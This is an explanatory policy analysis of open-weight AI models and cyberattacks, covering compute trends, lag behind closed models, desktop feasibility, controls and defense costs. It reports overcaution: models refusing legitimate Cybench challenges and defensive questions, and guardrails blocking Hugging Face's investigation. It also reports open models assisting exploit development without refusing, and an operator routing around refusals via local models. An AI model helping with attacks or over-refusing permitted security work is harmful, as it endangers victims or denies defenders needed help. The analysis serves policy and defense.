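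Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work, mostly because newer chips have faster memory and faster links to other chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

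This growth has not brought rents down, because demand grew as well. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. In an analysis of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI predicts that a shortage would raise the price of the best models, while smaller ones would quickly catch up with today's frontier. A shortage would therefore hurt an attacker who needs the newest model more than one who can manage with GLM-5.3.

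The number of tokens per task has no clear trend, because reasoning models write more tokens but stronger models waste fewer steps. In the defensive exercises run by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 made 309 tool calls and scored 88%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash made 4,450 and scored 73%.

### How far open models trail

Epoch AI's estimates show open models trailing closed ones by longer in cyber than in general ability. Its *Open-weight models* puts the average lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. On Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, the best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of 6–7 months earlier. In July, using older models, AISI estimated a cyber lag of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months.

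AISI calls this lag preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to find and fix flaws before models with similar abilities become available without safeguards. The lag is under a year in all of these estimates, so it gives no protection to defenders who need longer than that to replace an old system.

### When a server run might fit on a desktop

A desktop with 128 GB of memory has room for perhaps 110 GB of weights once the KV cache and other software have their share. A model as capable as GLM-5.3 would therefore have to be about 3.5 times smaller. If the size needed for a fixed level of ability shrinks by a factor *r* each year, the wait is

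years = ln(reduction needed) ÷ ln(*r*)

Nobody has measured *r* for long attacks, so the table uses the yearly improvement in algorithms instead, which is 3.22× (interval 1.54× to 6.75×). The starting date is late August 2026, when Z.AI published the weights.

| Machine | Room for weights | Reduction needed | At 6.75× a year | At 3.22× | At 1.54× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two linked desktops | 225 GB | 1.7× | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
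| One 128 GB desktop | 110 GB | 3.5× | 8 months | 13 months | 35 months |
| One 32 GB gaming card | 24 GB | 16× | 18 months | 29 months | 77 months |

The central estimate for a single desktop is about September 2027, with a range from spring 2027 to summer 2029. Speed shouldn't be an obstacle, because if the smaller model used the same share of its parameters for each token as GLM-5 does, it would read about 6 GB per token, well under half of what Qwen3.8-27B reads on the same machine.

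The uncertainty is wider than the table shows because the borrowed rate is for prices, not memory requirements. A mixture-of-experts design makes a model cheaper to run without making it smaller, so memory requirements may fall more slowly than prices.

Other measurements of how quickly smaller models are improving differ widely. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, used test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a fixed score had fallen about tenfold in a year, which would bring the single-desktop date forward to early 2027. But that score was 35% on a set of general tests, a low bar compared with a 32-step intrusion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested the factual knowledge of 100 open models and found that scores at a fixed size had hardly risen, although reasoning had improved. Scores would have risen by about 15 points a year if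 knowledge per parameter had doubled every 3.5 months, the rate often claimed for ability in general.

An attack agent needs both. It can look up some facts with its tools, but a small model with no information about an obscure server program may not search for the right ones.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on a single gaming card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. If that still holds, and GLM-5.3 trails the frontier by 6 to 7 months, a model on a gaming card should match GLM-5.3 by early 2027, at least a year sooner than the table suggests. Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the practical lag may be longer. Small models have also done well on short security exercises and poorly on long ones, which supports the table's later dates. But Qwen3.8-27B's programming score is close to GLM-5.2's, which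 is a reason not to rely on those dates.

Hardware could also change the date. A newsletter on local AI, *The Hardware Stood Still*, predicted that 128 GB would remain the memory limit for a single machine through at least the end of 2026. This is one writer's guess, though high memory prices make it plausible. A model can also become more capable of attacks without changing size, as GLM-5.3 did over GLM-5.2.

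### What each control can reach

| Control | Limit it acts on | Whom it mainly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by hosting providers | Access to hosted tokens | Anyone who self-hosts |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Access to rented servers | Owners of hardware, users of stolen accounts |
| Export controls on chips | Access to large clusters in restricted countries | Users of gaming cards, renters abroad |
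| Removal of modified models by hosting sites | Ease of finding a model without safeguards | People who have a copy or can make one |
| Delayed release of weights | The date when self-hosting becomes possible | Everyone, once the delay ends |
| Removal of attack material from training | The model's success rate | People who retrain the model or use another |

Most of these controls are meant to keep attackers from getting a machine or a provider, and none directly raises the price of a token. This fits the earlier finding that access limits attackers more than money does.

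### Do providers of open models notice misuse?

The limited evidence suggests that providers often don't notice attacks. No provider stopped the browser attacks by Ament and colleagues. The researchers write that their actions looked the same as a real attacker's, except that they were framed as a security exercise. A criminal would also claim to be running an exercise. But this was only one customer, and a provider might have noticed without acting.

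Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals and filtered answers on the Cybench hacking challenges. DeepSeek's two V4 models, used through hosting providers, refused none of 231 attempts. Among closed models, GPT-5.5 refused 7 of 117, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and Claude Fable 5 refused all 117. Refusal rates therefore varied widely between models, but the challenges are legitimate exercises, so hosts had no strong reason to step in. The count also misses any provider that silently logs the traffic and bans the customer later. Kimi K3 also helped with exploit development and offensive operations without objecting when the British and American institutes tested it.

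The refusals that pushed BOSSAI's operator toward local models are evidence on the other side.

If providers did watch closely, small attackers would be affected most. A person with $300 a month can buy six hosted runs of GLM-5.2, but without a host could only rent a server for two runs at most. If each run has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success falls from 47% to 19%, and the attacker also has to find a server and set up the software. A ransomware group with $25,000 a month could rent its own server for 19 days and might be little affected.

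### Controls on chips and customers

Identity checks on cloud customers would cover that server. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but not domestic ones. It had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. The EU AI Act regulates AI models and systems, and does not generally require cloud companies to identify the people who rent their chips. Many companies verify their customers' identities anyway, to prevent fraud and comply with sanctions, but this does not show what the customers use the machines for.

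A rule based on the amount of computing power would not separate attackers from other customers either. The developer in Peng and colleagues' study processed 906 million tokens in 28 days of ordinary programming, the same amount as nine long attack runs. Puri simulated simpler crimes (phishing, disinformation, voice cloning and deepfake campaigns) with models of under 30 billion parameters and estimated that ten old V100 chips, available on eBay for thousands of dollars, could run any of them. Typical business and academic workloads needed more computing power than any of these campaigns, so a threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would also block those workloads.

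Export controls work on a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That gap matters far less for attacks than for training frontier models or serving millions of customers. The 100-server state service in the earlier estimates needs 800 chips, while Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2026.

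The controls may also have lowered the hardware requirement for everyone. Yutong Zhang, the president of Moonshot AI, told the World Economic Forum that her company couldn't simply scale up its computing power, and that this "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency" (Fortune, 2026). It is hard to say how much of that efficiency would have come anyway, since American companies also have good reasons to cut costs. Either way, attackers also benefit from the savings once Moonshot publishes the weights.

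### Controls on release

Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Moonshot had similarly released Kimi K3 as a hosted model first, on July 16, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model between those dates.

A delay stops every self-hoster, including states and criminals with their own hardware. But a two-week delay adds only about 7% to a lag of 6 to 7 months. Two weeks is long enough to ship two weekly versions of Firefox but too short for a hospital to replace its old machines.

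Moonshot also removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal erased about a sixth of the gain. Even so, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept up with Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's newer ranges.

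*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that hacking ability comes mostly from general reasoning and programming skill, which filtering leaves in place, and that an agent can look up missing information while it works. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model on attack material. Filtering is probably most effective against attackers who can't retrain the model, and for obscure techniques that the model can't work out for itself.

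Taking modified models off hosting sites has a narrower effect. It would have made things harder for someone like BOSSAI's operator, but it doesn't affect the original versions of models that rarely refuse requests, and copies can move to another site. A restrictive license, such as the one Moonshot used for Kimi K3, is similarly limited because criminals can ignore it, although hosting companies have to comply.

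The law mostly leaves these decisions to developers. De Gregorio explains that the EU AI Act exempts free and open-source models from most obligations unless they pose a "systemic risk". It is unclear which models count as open source: most open-weight models don't qualify under a strict reading, while a loose one lets some dangerous models escape scrutiny. In the United States, the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

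### Objections to the controls

Guardrails already hinder legitimate users. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on American models blocked its requests. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused 5 of 93 purely defensive questions. One remedy is to verify defenders and give them fuller access, which OpenAI already does in tiers and Z.AI did briefly with GLM-5.3. This works for established security companies, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program may have no credentials to show.

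Monitoring also reduces privacy. A law firm or a hospital may have good reasons to keep its prompts from a provider, but a provider that looks for attackers has to scan everybody's traffic. Automated scanning, with human review of the rare alarms, would reduce the intrusion. Customers who can't accept even that could host the model themselves, but any exception for private self-hosting would also cover the attackers whom monitoring misses.

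A banned customer can also move to another provider, another country or a black market. The usual reply is that limits on computing power at least keep campaigns small, but Puri objects that harm doesn't always grow with scale. For long cyberattacks, the reply seems stronger the less reliable open models are. An attacker who succeeds in 1% of runs needs about a hundred runs for one success, and moving that much work between providers takes time and raises the chance of getting caught. This protection shrinks as success rates rise, because the attacker needs fewer runs.

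### What defense costs

Cheap inference also helps defenders find flaws to fix. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws in software including the Linux kernel, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. It also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos as a sign that AI is finding them at scale.

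Searching one's own software for flaws is nearly the same work as attacking it, so cheaper tokens help defenders as much as attackers. But defenders have to keep paying. If Mozilla spent $1,000 on a Firefox-type attack against each weekly release, it would pay $52,000 a year, while an attacker with a working method could wait for a promising release and pay $1,000 once. Mozilla can afford this because it comes to a few hundredths of a cent for each of its 200 million users. A company with unusual software that only it uses can't spread the cost this way.

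Watching a network costs more. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 answered questions about recorded intrusions for about 31 cents each. At that price, a company that investigated 1,000 alerts a day would spend about $113,000 a year, enough for an attacker to buy almost 2,500 runs on GLM-5.2. That figure excludes the cost of storing the logs and paying people to review the answers. However, the company's spending covers all attackers at once, not just one.

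Extra spending also improved results less on defense. A higher spending limit had added about ten points to DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate on Cybench, but doubling the limit on the investigations from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The comparison is rough, because the defensive limit started higher and some models could answer many of the questions from memory. If the pattern holds more widely, falling prices will help attackers more than they help defenders who read logs.

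Finding a flaw protects people only once the fix is installed. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they can ship them and to move fixes from test versions to users faster. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build their own attack agents, confine them to audited cyber ranges and use the results to train agents that only defend. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that stopping one attack can help a system fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organization SaferAI told The Next Web that the claim is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

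Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The second poll came within weeks of the release of GLM-5.3's weights and before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's. A poll of individuals would also miss most attacks on companies.
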